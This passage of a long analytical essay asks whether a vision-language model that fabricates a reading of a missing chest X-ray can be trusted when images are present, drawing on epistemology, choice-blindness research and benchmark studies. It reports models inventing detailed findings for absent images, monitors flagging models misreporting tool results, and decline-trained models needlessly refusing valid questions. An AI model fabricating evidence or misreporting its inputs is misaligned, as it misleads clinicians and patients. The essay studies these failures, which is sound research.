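The conclusion doesn't follow on either a broad or a narrow meaning of "process". If the word broadly means turning whatever input arrives into likely text, the fabrication and the correct readings come from the same process. But that process can run with or without an image, so the fact that it used no image once doesn't show that it never uses one. If the word narrowly means answering from the question alone, the fabrication certainly came from that process, but the argument assumes that the correct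 readings did too, which is what it was supposed to prove.

Conee and Feldman doubted that anyone could find a principled way to choose the right type. In practice, the doctor can use the narrowest type that they can recognize in advance and have enough checked cases for. "Questions with a confirmed upload" meets that standard. "Questions on which the model used the image" would be more informative, but the doctor can't recognize those cases from the screen.

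### What survives of the argument

A weaker version of the argument doesn't need the claim about processes. The model can write the same kind of description with or without an image, so the reader can't tell from the description whether it used one. Asadi and colleagues make this point, warning that nobody can detect the failure from a model's accuracy or its written reasoning alone.

John Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater explains how much damage this does. A defeater takes away a person's justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief, or more exactly, that the evidence would have been there only if the belief were true. The blue light shining on the widget was an undercutting defeater, since it gave no reason to think the widget was some other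 color. A fabrication is also an undercutting defeater for anyone who takes a detailed description as a sign that the upload worked.

How much confidence the doctor should lose therefore depends on what it was based on. A doctor who was impressed by the reports' precise, professional wording should lose most of the confidence it inspired. A doctor who ignored the wording and trusted the model because it had correctly read many X-rays from patients with misleading symptoms should lose none on this account. For either doctor, the fabrication may still be evidence against grounding, as in the comparison of G and S.

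Crispin Wright's objection to McDowell resembles this weaker argument. Wright grants that a person may really be seeing an apple, but argues that the skeptic can still say the person is entitled only to be agnostic about whether they are. McDowell replies that disjunctivism removes one reason for thinking that people's grounds are always as poor as a hallucinating person's, and was never meant to prove to a skeptic that people are not deceived. The doctor can do better than McDowell's perceiver, because further evidence, such as an upload log, can remove an undercutting defeater.

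### Which counterfactual matters

It is tempting to add that the model "would have said pneumonia anyway", so even its correct diagnoses can't amount to knowledge. This appeals to a condition that Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), now usually called sensitivity. A person's belief that p, formed by method M, is sensitive if:

*were p false, and were the person to use M to decide whether p, the person would not come to believe p through M.*

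The condition applies to the case where p is false but everything else is as close as possible to how it actually is. If p is "this X-ray shows pneumonia", then in that case the same patient has the same cough, the doctor asks the same question and the upload works, but the X-ray shows clear lungs. The model passes if it doesn't report pneumonia there. What it writes when the X-ray is missing doesn't affect whether it passes. Similarly, someone who guesses that it is raining whenever the blinds are closed may still judge the weather well when they are open.

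The fabrication does matter for the doctor's other beliefs, if the doctor holds them because of how the description reads:

| The doctor's belief | Closest situation in which it is false | Would the doctor still believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray shows pneumonia | The X-ray arrives and shows clear lungs | The fabrication doesn't settle this |
| The model based its answer on the X-ray | The X-ray arrives, but the model answers from the question | Probably, since the model can write such a description without an image |
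| The X-ray reached the model | The upload fails | Yes, on any occasion when the model fabricates |

A model that relies on a text shortcut would fail the sensitivity test for pneumonia, because it reports pneumonia whenever the doctor mentions a cough and a fever, whether the lungs are clouded or clear. It might still be right for 90% of such patients, so an answer can be likely to be true without being sensitive. A swap test, which replaces the X-ray with one that shows clear lungs, checks for sensitivity almost directly.

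Nozick's condition also has the odd consequence that someone can know a statement without knowing something that obviously follows from it. For example, "the model is describing an X-ray that shows pneumonia" implies "the model received an X-ray". If a clear X-ray would be a smaller departure from the facts than a failed upload, the doctor's belief in the first statement can be sensitive while belief in the second is not. The doctor would then know the first statement but not the second. Nozick accepted this kind of consequence, but many philosophers see it as a reason to deny that knowledge requires sensitivity. Sensitivity still identifies the right comparison for judging a reading.

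The generality problem returns here, because the condition mentions a method. Nozick counted methods as the same if they are the same in the experience of the person using them. By that standard, a doctor who simply believes the model's reports uses the same method whether or not the X-ray arrives. A doctor who checks the upload log first uses a different method, and doesn't believe that an X-ray arrived when none did.

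### The same inference about people

Psychologists have made much the same inference about people who explain their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the rejected one.

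People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned or identified later. In most of the other cases, people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were afraid to say so. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found it again with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

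People explained real and swapped choices in very similar ways. In the 2005 experiment, three raters who didn't know which explanations were which scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the scores for the two kinds showed no difference. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, then collected explanations from another 80 people and compared 228 about real choices with 163 about swapped ones. They used more than 30 measures, including hesitations, pronouns and word length. In the longer explanations, nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. With so many measures, a few differences of that size are likely to appear by chance, and neither survives a statistical correction for the number of measures. The measures were sensitive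 enough to pick up more than 20 differences between men's and women's explanations.

In 2005, Johansson and colleagues noted that a "radical reading" of their results would cast suspicion on the explanations of real choices too. In a commentary on the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard wrote that the similarity between real and confabulated justifications implies that both may come from the same processes. This is the common-process argument with "may" in place of "must". But the 2005 explanations contain some evidence against a single process. A few people holding the wrong photograph gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praising a smile when the woman in that photograph looked solemn. They must have been drawing on a memory of the original choice.

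Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether people could use that memory with help. Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Petitmengin's team repeated the experiment with 30 people and three swaps each. After two of the swaps, the interviewer asked for reasons, as before. After the other, the interviewer left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the person recall the moment of choosing, with questions such as "what did you look at first?", before the person turned it over. People detected 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after the guided interview and 16 of 48 (33%) without it.

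The difference is large, especially since a longer delay should have made the original face harder to remember. But the study was small. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swaps, although the researchers checked that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces. Being asked repeatedly to recall their choice could also have made people more alert to a mismatch.

Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that people who receive no help just comment on the photograph in front of them, whether or not they chose it. If so, the common-process argument is right about those unaided explanations, because even the explanations of real choices didn't draw on the memory of choosing. But people had that memory and could use it when the interviewer directed them to it, so the argument is wrong about what they are capable of. A vision-language model might similarly ignore an X-ray when the doctor's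 question nearly gives away the answer, but use it when the question gives no clue. The researchers discovered what people could remember by changing the conditions under which they explained their choices, which comparing more explanations would not have revealed.

These experiments are only a partial analogy. The people were explaining their own choices and had a photograph in front of them, while the doctor's model was describing something outside itself and had no image. Vogel writes in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* that very little is known about the mechanisms of choice blindness.

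### The argument from character

An older, legal version of the character argument is the maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, "false in one thing, false in all things". Its strict form requires a court to reject all testimony from a witness who has lied about one matter. Modern jury instructions in the United States are usually permissive. Under New York's model instructions for criminal trials, for example, if a witness intentionally gave false testimony about a material fact, jurors may disregard all of that witness's testimony, or disregard the untruthful part and accept the rest.

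Many judges dislike even a mild version of the maxim. In *Kadia v. Mukasey*, a US federal appeals court decision, Posner (2007) called it a "discredited doctrine" and quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, who had dismissed it as "primitive psychology". The case concerned an asylum seeker from Cameroon who said that the authorities there had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for his politics. An immigration judge disbelieved him, partly because of small inconsistencies. He had given the date of an arrest four years earlier as January 8 in one place and January 28 in another. The judge also suspected him of forging a supporting affidavit because it and his own statement both misspelled "diehard" as "die heart", but Posner pointed out that "die heart" is a common variant in Cameroon.

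Posner mainly criticized the immigration judge for failing to separate material lies from innocent mistakes, trivial inconsistencies and harmless exaggerations. Witnesses often misspeak, and few trials would reach a judgment if every slip discredited all of a witness's testimony. But Posner accepted that some slips can justify doubting the rest of the testimony, because they show that the witness is a liar or has a completely unreliable memory. The court ordered a new hearing instead of accepting the man's account, because the record contained other inconsistencies that might have justified disbelief.

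The US Real ID Act allows immigration judges to consider falsehoods that don't go to the heart of an asylum claim, and another appeals court had read it as reviving the maxim. Posner doubted this, because the law also requires judges to consider "the totality of the circumstances", so a misspelling could not by itself discredit otherwise persuasive testimony.

By these standards, a fabricated X-ray reading is clearly material, because it concerns what the doctor asked about and could lead to unnecessary treatment. It is harder to decide whether the fabrication is more like a lie or a mistake.

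### Why one dishonest act can matter more than one mistake

Psychologists have an explanation for why the distinction between lies and mistakes matters so much to people. In *A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (1979), Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people have different expectations about morality and ability. They expect dishonest people to behave honestly much of the time, since they often lose nothing by it, but they expect honest people hardly ever to behave dishonestly. One dishonest act is therefore much more revealing than one honest act. The reverse is true of ability. Skilled people sometimes do badly because they are tired or not trying, but unskilled people can rarely perform excellently, so one excellent performance reveals more than one failure.

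Likelihood ratios show why this can be reasonable. Suppose an honest laboratory technician invents a test result once in 1,000 shifts, and a dishonest one once in 10. A single invented result is then 100 times as likely if the technician is dishonest. Suppose also that a skilled radiologist misreads one X-ray in 10 and an unskilled one misreads four in 10. A single misreading is only four times as likely if the radiologist is unskilled. But suppose the skilled radiologist solves half of a set of very hard cases and the unskilled one solves 1%. A single success is then 50 times as likely if the radiologist is skilled.

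The technician's invented result is strong evidence only because honest technicians almost never invent results, but nobody has shown that grounded models almost never fabricate. With the earlier figures of 60% for grounded models and 95% for models that use shortcuts, a fabrication is only about 1.6 times as likely from a shortcut model as from a grounded one. People who judge the model as they would the technician are using a likelihood ratio from their experience with people.

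People don't always judge a chatbot's errors that way. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked to a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about nutrition or sleep. When the chatbot corrected itself, some of them described the error as a good-faith mistake and the correction as a sign of honesty. The chatbot had a name and had made small talk, which may have encouraged such language. But the same false output can look like a failure of competence or of character depending on what the chatbot does next, so people's impressions are a poor guide to which it was.

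### Fabrication without an intent to deceive

A liar has some idea of the truth and tries to lead others away from it. The doctor's model may have nothing like this intention, and Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* may describe it better. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, and says whatever suits the purpose at hand. Such statements can be true, because they are bullshit only in the sense that the speaker is indifferent to the truth.

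*ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that language models produce at least soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intent to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. The paper's reason is that designers built the models to produce text that looks like human writing, not to convey truths. On this view, the problem extends to the correct answers, because the model produces them with the same indifference as the false ones.

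If the thesis is right, though, a fabrication adds little to the case for it. The argument rests on how developers build language models, so it applied to the doctor's model before the upload failed and would have applied if the model had declined to answer. The thesis also doesn't settle the doctor's question, because a model can be indifferent to truth and still be reliable. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but people can reasonably trust it because its reading depends on the temperature. The doctor needs a grounded answer, whether or not anything in the model resembles caring about the truth.

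The premise about design is open to challenge too. Developers now also reward models for correct answers during training, for example on mathematics problems with known solutions. This makes the truth of a model's answers one of the things that shape its behavior, though it doesn't give the model a human concern for truth. How far this carries over to chest X-rays is a separate question. Sarah Fisher, in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), argues that language models can bullshit, in the sense of answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable safeguards can prevent it. If Fisher is right, whether a particular model bullshits depends on how that model works, which neither the general argument nor a single fabrication can establish.

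The comparison with a lie would be stronger if the model's internal activations encoded the absence of an image and the model described one anyway. This still would not prove an intent to deceive, since that information might not have affected the answer. It would also be a reason for some optimism about grounding, because the model would at least be distinguishing having an image from not having one.

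The character argument is right that some risk remains when the upload works. The fabrication shows that the model has, at least once, filled a gap in its evidence with something plausible instead of reporting the gap. An attached X-ray can have gaps too. It may be blurred, or cropped so that the bottom of one lung is missing, and the doctor may ask about that part. A model that invents a whole X-ray might also invent the missing part of one, so the doctor has more reason to question a finding there than in a part of the lung that is clearly visible.

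## Experiments that take the input away

The doctor's estimate of grounding depended on how often grounded models describe missing images, which nobody has measured. But researchers can withhold images from many models and count how often they describe them anyway. They can also count how many questions the models still answer correctly, which shows how much of their accuracy could come from the text alone.

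### How often models describe missing images

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University published Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories that range from brain scans and birds to license plates and circuit diagrams. The team sent the questions to models without any images. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." They gave no other instructions. GPT-5 then judged each response, and the mirage rate was the share of responses that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

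The average rates above 60% mentioned earlier come from this test, whose models included versions of GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some newer versions had higher rates than the ones they replaced. The invented details were often specific. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number as BYR 3342 and the number of people in a crowd as 98.

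Small additions to the prompt made fabrication more common. Researchers who evaluate vision-language models often tell them to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves their answers about real images. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction, most models fabricated 90–100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues also found that the models acknowledged missing images more often in their public chat apps than through their APIs, perhaps because the apps have extra safeguards. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question seemed to cancel that advantage. If a hospital's software added a similar line whenever someone tried to upload a file, a failed upload would be more likely to lead to a fabrication.

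To see what models invent, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. Diseases together outnumbered "normal" results and missing diagnoses, though those two were among the most common single results. The model's most frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The team tested only this model for a bias toward disease. They told it that an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", and that request may have encouraged it to name a disease. Fabrications can also be falsely reassuring. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray and concluded that the X-ray showed no acute abnormality.

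### How much accuracy survives

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six widely used benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones toward the top. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of the questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, without seeing any images. With the images it correctly answered 61.5%, so its mirage score was 71%.

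Luck accounts for part of GPT-5.1's 71% mirage score, so the score doesn't show that the model ignored the images for 71% of its right answers. MicroVQA questions have up to five options, so random choices would get at least 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from its accuracy both with and without images lowers the ratio to 57%. Luck matters even more on yes-or-no questions, where a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would also have a mirage score of 71%.

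The prompts also named the benchmark, and the team found that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. This suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's patterns from copies on the internet. It would not have that help when answering a doctor's question about a new patient.

A high mirage score shows that the model could use shortcuts in the text, but not that it did so when it had the image. GPT-5.1 scored 18 points higher on MicroVQA with the images, so they affected some of its answers. They may also have affected many more that it would have gotten right without them.

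The paper states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Not all of its counts for Gemini 3 Pro fit this claim. On MicroVQA, the model correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run with different settings.

The team also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it fell in 23 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two modes, reasoning cautiously from the question when told to guess and also exploiting hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image. That is possible, but the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason and may simply have changed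 how the model approached the questions. Either way, benchmark designers who look for guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them. A fabricated diagnosis can also be better informed than an openly labeled guess from the same model, so a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the model had an image.

The most striking result came from the text-only model mentioned earlier, which has only 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions that it hadn't trained on, it outscored all the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned how the benchmark's questions and answers usually go, which the radiologists had no reason to study. It can't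 have learned to read X-rays, because it never received one, so a high ReXVQA score is not good proof that a model is using the images.

Asadi and colleagues claim that current tests often can't distinguish seeing from very good guessing, so they also built cleaned versions of three benchmarks. They "do not claim that models never use images" or that every high benchmark score is invalid, and they say they haven't identified the internal mechanism behind the fabrications.

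### Developers' own tests

OpenAI ran its own missing-image test, using chart questions from the CharXiv benchmark. According to *Introducing GPT-5*, the earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a document that reports safety tests of GPT-5.2, gives these rates of attempted answers:

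| Type of question about a missing chart | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules for the answer's format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Looser rules | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI found that some prompts had strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 tended to follow the format instead of declining to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, and OpenAI calls it partial. The rate rose by 20 points even under the looser rules, and the strict rules made almost no difference to GPT-5.1.

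In the same document's results, GPT-5.2 fabricated more than GPT-5.1 but was mostly no less reliable in other ways. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception, such as misreporting what a tool had returned, in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's real conversations, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. When the web browsing tool was broken, the two models had nearly the same failure rate (9.1% and 9.4%). GPT-5.2 also made factual errors about as often as GPT-5.1 or slightly less. It did worse on impossible coding tasks, with a rate of 25.6% compared with 17.6%, though OpenAI considers some of that behavior arguably benign. None of these tests measured how well the models read charts that were present, so they are only indirect evidence about the doctor's question.

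A model can also get better at answering while asking for missing information less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking when information might be missing. Yet its overall score rose from 94.5% to 96.6% on the same set of criteria, which also cover many other aspects of a good answer.

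Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucinations, which include inventing the content of a missing input. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that require tools the model doesn't have and another 500 with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. It reports that 84.8% of responses had no such hallucinations. But *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the caption of a chart of hallucination rates in the same system card seems to contradict the chart's title. If the 84.8% comes from that chart, it isn't reliable.

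### Why the rates disagree

The published rates vary enormously, even for the same model:

| Test | What the model received | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | A question with no image | No mention of a missing image and no uncertainty | Above 60% on average |
| OpenAI | A chart question with no image | A confident answer | o3 86.7%, GPT-5 9% |
| Vohra | A request to diagnose a chest X-ray, with no image | A diagnosis of pneumonia | GPT-5.4 7%, Claude Opus 4.7 0% |
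| *Detect Before You Leap* | A question with a black or unrelated image | No uncertainty | Claude Opus 4.8 76%, GPT-5.4 97% |

The last row converts the paper's figures, which are shares of all inputs, into shares of the bad inputs alone.

GPT-5.4 has a rate of 7% in one row and 97% in another, but the two tests measured different things. Vohra attached nothing and counted only diagnoses of pneumonia. In *Detect Before You Leap*, the model always received a picture, and two thirds of the bad inputs were real photographs, scans or documents that didn't match the question. The automated judge checked only whether the model expressed uncertainty. If a question about a tumor came with a picture of a dog and the model confidently described the dog, the judge would count a failure, even though the model had reported what it was shown.

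*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* scored the same untrained models with two judges. The judge that saw only the text of each response put the failure rates at 70–98%, while the one that also had a description of the image put them at 45–88%. Even the second judge was too harsh. When people labeled 420 responses, they agreed with only about 60% of its findings of fabrication.

The two figures for GPT-5 are harder to reconcile. It was among the models that averaged above 60% on Phantom-0, but its rate was 9% in OpenAI's CharXiv test. Phantom-0 mostly asks short questions about what a picture shows, while CharXiv asks about charts. The tests also differed in how much reasoning the models did and how the judges defined a failure. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gap.

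The doctor needs the fabrication rate for their own software and way of asking. Suppose the hospital's system allows only one-word answers, which raises a grounded model's fabrication rate to 89%. If a model that relies on shortcuts fabricates 95% of the time, one fabrication would lower the doctor's confidence that the model is grounded only from 90% to 89%. The same fabrication would be more informative if the software had let the model respond that the X-ray was missing.

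### Catching a bad image before the answer

A separate program can check the image before anyone sees the model's answer. The one in *Detect Before You Leap* uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP processes a picture in layers, and the program compares the question with small patches of the picture at each layer. If the picture is relevant, some patches should match the question more and more closely in later layers.

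This check let through 10% of the bad inputs. Combining it with other signals, including the vision-language model's assessment of the image, reduced that to 8–10%, depending on the model. The checks add about a sixth of a second to each answer.

The combined software caught almost every black image, so it would probably catch a failed upload that left a blank picture. It is much less useful if the system sends another patient's X-ray. On the chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, CLIP's scores were no better than chance at telling the right image from another chest X-ray. When the researchers left ReXVQA out of the software's training, the software missed about a third of the bad inputs in that benchmark.

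The researchers also asked each vision-language model to label the image as relevant, unrelated or blank before answering. The share of bad inputs accepted fell from 76% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 97% to 24% for GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't exact, because the scoring now used the model's label instead of the judge's search for uncertainty. But the drops are large enough to suggest that these models can often recognize an unsuitable image, even though they rarely say so unless asked. Some weaker models improved little, and one accepted every image.

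Asadi and colleagues describe another check, which they used in a companion study of heart scans. A coordinating program rephrases the question and also asks it without the image. If the answer is much the same without the image, the model may not have used it. They report that this cut the system's mirage rate to zero without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. The individual models inside the system still fabricated when tested alone, so a system's low mirage rate may be weak evidence about the model that reads the images.

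### Why a model that reads images might still invent them

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* suggests why models answer when they could have recognized that the image was unsuitable. In ordinary training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer. It assigns a probability to that answer, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the examples, so it is small when the model gives correct answers a high probability.

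The paper's Proposition 2 concerns missing images. If every training example comes with the right image, the loss doesn't depend at all on what the model does without one. Two models can have exactly the same loss even if one always declines when the image is missing and the other always invents something. The paper then supposes that the model fills this gap by averaging over the images it would expect:

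P(answer | question, no image) = sum over possible images of P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

Here P(answer | question, image) is the probability the model gives an answer when it has that image, and P(image | question) is the probability, based on the training data, that the image accompanies the question. Suppose 70% of the training X-rays that came with the question "What does this chest X-ray show?" showed pneumonia, and the rest showed clear lungs. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would still fabricate a finding whenever the X-ray was missing, reporting pneumonia 70% of the time and clear lungs 30% of the time.

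This conflicts with a remark by Asadi and colleagues, who expect a grounded model to decline and ask for the missing data. A well-designed model should do this, but on the paper's account ordinary training doesn't teach a model to do so, however well it reads images. The account also fits the bias toward disease, since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy. The researchers assume the averaging and prove only that ordinary training doesn't determine what a model does when data is missing.

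Proposition 1 concerns models that ignore the image even when they have it. It compares the lowest loss that any model can reach with the lowest loss available to a model whose answers never change with the image:

lowest loss without using images − lowest loss using images = I(answer; image | question)

The term on the right is called conditional mutual information. It measures how much the image reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the question. If the question leaves two answers equally likely and the image always settles which is correct, the difference is 1 bit per question. If the wording makes one of them 95% likely, the difference falls to 0.29 bits, and at 99% it falls to 0.08 bits.

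When the wording gives away most answers, a model that ignores its images has only a slightly higher loss than one that uses them. Using the images still lowers the loss if they reveal anything at all, so Proposition 1 doesn't imply that the model will ignore them. The researchers suspect that models often rely on shortcuts because the language model has already learned so much from text before anyone connects it to images. The benefit of using images also varies by field. Across the ten fields in their benchmark, which range from chest X-rays to scanned documents, having the image raised accuracy by as little as 1 percentage point and as much as 77. The shortcut hypothesis is more plausible for the doctor's model if the doctor's questions resemble those in the fields where images helped least.

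Ordinary training teaches neither grounded models nor shortcut models to decline when an image is missing, so the propositions together support a row near the top of the earlier table of fabrication rates, where the doctor's confidence barely changes. But this argument applies only to models whose training included no examples with missing images. Claude Opus 4.7, which declined every time in Vohra's test, may have been trained on such examples.

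### Training models to decline

The researchers tested their explanation by adding the missing cases to the training data. The first stage of their method adjusts the component that connects the picture to the language model, rewarding it when a question matches its own image better than other images. The second stage trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each in four versions: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer the first version and decline the other three.

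Fabrications fell in all 15 training runs, to the 3–18% mentioned earlier. The researchers then tested one model on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training. Fabrications fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy on the right images hardly changed (56.3% to 56.7%).

On the main test, accuracy rose in seven runs and fell in eight. The usual drawback was that the trained models needlessly refused to answer. In four runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions about good images, compared with 2.6% before training. In the worst run, InternVL3-8B declined 44% of these questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

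The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of the data, using only the second stage:

| Images used in the extra training | Fabrications: black image | Fabrications: wrong image, same field | Fabrications: wrong image, other field | Good images declined | Accuracy on good images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% | 49% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% | 56% |
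| Right and black images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% | 59% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% | 52% |

Training only on right images made the model more accurate but also made it fabricate almost every time. Someone who chose between the first two models by their fabrication rates would pick the less accurate one. Some of the increase in fabrication may come from a habit of giving short, direct answers, since telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall fabrication rate from 45% to 90%. That would fit what OpenAI found with strict output rules.

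In the third row, a model trained to decline black images declined all of them but still gave fabricated answers to 92% of wrong images. In another test, a model trained to decline unanswerable questions about good images still fabricated answers to 77% of the bad ones. A developer could therefore fix the exact failure the doctor saw and leave the model just as likely to describe the wrong patient's X-ray.

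These results are evidence against the idea that fabrication is an unavoidable by-product of whatever produces the correct answers. Training can sharply reduce fabrication with little loss of accuracy, or increase both fabrication and accuracy. The first stage of the method provides further evidence. It was meant to tie questions more closely to their images, but when used alone it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fabrication rate from 45% to 73%.

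But accuracy doesn't show that the model bases its answers on the image. Some evidence suggests that the retrained model uses the image at least to decide whether to answer. It declines to answer for most wrong images from the same field, which it couldn't do without using what they show. When the researchers blurred good images, a version trained with only the second stage declined up to 75% of them, compared with 22% when they were sharp. But once the model decides to answer, it might still take the answer from the question. Its decisions about whether to answer are also least reliable where the doctor most needs them. With the full method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still fabricated answers for 24% of wrong images from the same field. In a related test that left each field out of training in turn, chest X-rays were among the hardest cases.

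The evidence for the theory behind the method is weaker than the evidence that the method works. The researchers proved that one way of contrasting images rules out models that ignore the images, but when they trained a model that way, its fabrication rate stayed close to the original. The proof doesn't cover the different version they used in the first stage.

The experiments also used open models, with at most 72 billion parameters, that the researchers had retrained. The doctor is using a model as its developer released it, and wants to know whether released models that fabricate more also read attached X-rays less well. The experiments show that training can separate the two abilities, but they don't measure how closely the abilities go together in released models.

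## Experiments that test whether the answer depends on the input

The doctor can't retrain a released model, but can change the X-ray and see whether the answer changes. This tests grounding more directly than removing the X-ray, because the model still receives an X-ray, as it does in normal use.

Researchers use four main designs. A swap test replaces the image with one that has a different correct answer. An edit test changes only one part of the image. A conflict test keeps the image but adds a false statement about it to the text. A removal test withholds the image and compares the new answer with the original.

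Removing the input is the easiest of these experiments to run, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Lotfinia and colleagues asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Three of the models gave only "No" answers to questions about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy without X-rays depended only on how often "No" was correct. If every patient had been healthy, these models would have seemed not to need X-rays.

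### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues relied mainly on swaps. They took the questions that each model had answered correctly, kept the wording fixed, and substituted X-rays from two other patients. One of these patients matched the original on the finding in question, and the other did not. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer for the matching patient and change it for the other. The table covers five open-weight vision-language models, whose parameters anyone can download:

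| Model | With no image | Correct answers that changed: same finding | Correct answers that changed: opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Declined | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Answered | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Answered | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Answered | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Answered | 0% | 0% |

To measure how much the answers depend on the finding, the researchers subtract the share of answers that changed with the same finding from the share that changed with the opposite one. A model that ignores its images scores zero on any set of questions, however often it says "Yes". LLaVA-Med-7B said "Yes" to everything and scored zero. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 1.4 points, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. The other three scored between 23 and 31 points, so their answers depended on the X-rays.

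The table is also relevant to the doctor's estimate of grounding. Three of the five models used X-rays that were present, and two of those three, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-32B, also answered questions about missing X-rays. Both models that didn't use their X-rays also answered when the X-rays were missing. These counts give a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which would lower the doctor's confidence in grounding from 90% to 86%. However, five models are far too few for a reliable figure, and the prompt asked for a single word, which may have discouraged the models from reporting that the X-ray was missing.

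Even the models that used their images left about half of their correct answers unchanged when the finding was reversed. An unchanged answer is wrong for the new X-ray, but a model can give it by misreading the X-ray as well as by ignoring it, so these models didn't necessarily ignore half the X-rays. The researchers also tested a set of simple classifiers, one per finding, which received only the X-ray and so had no question wording to exploit. They still left 40% of their correct answers unchanged. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%, so misreading was common.

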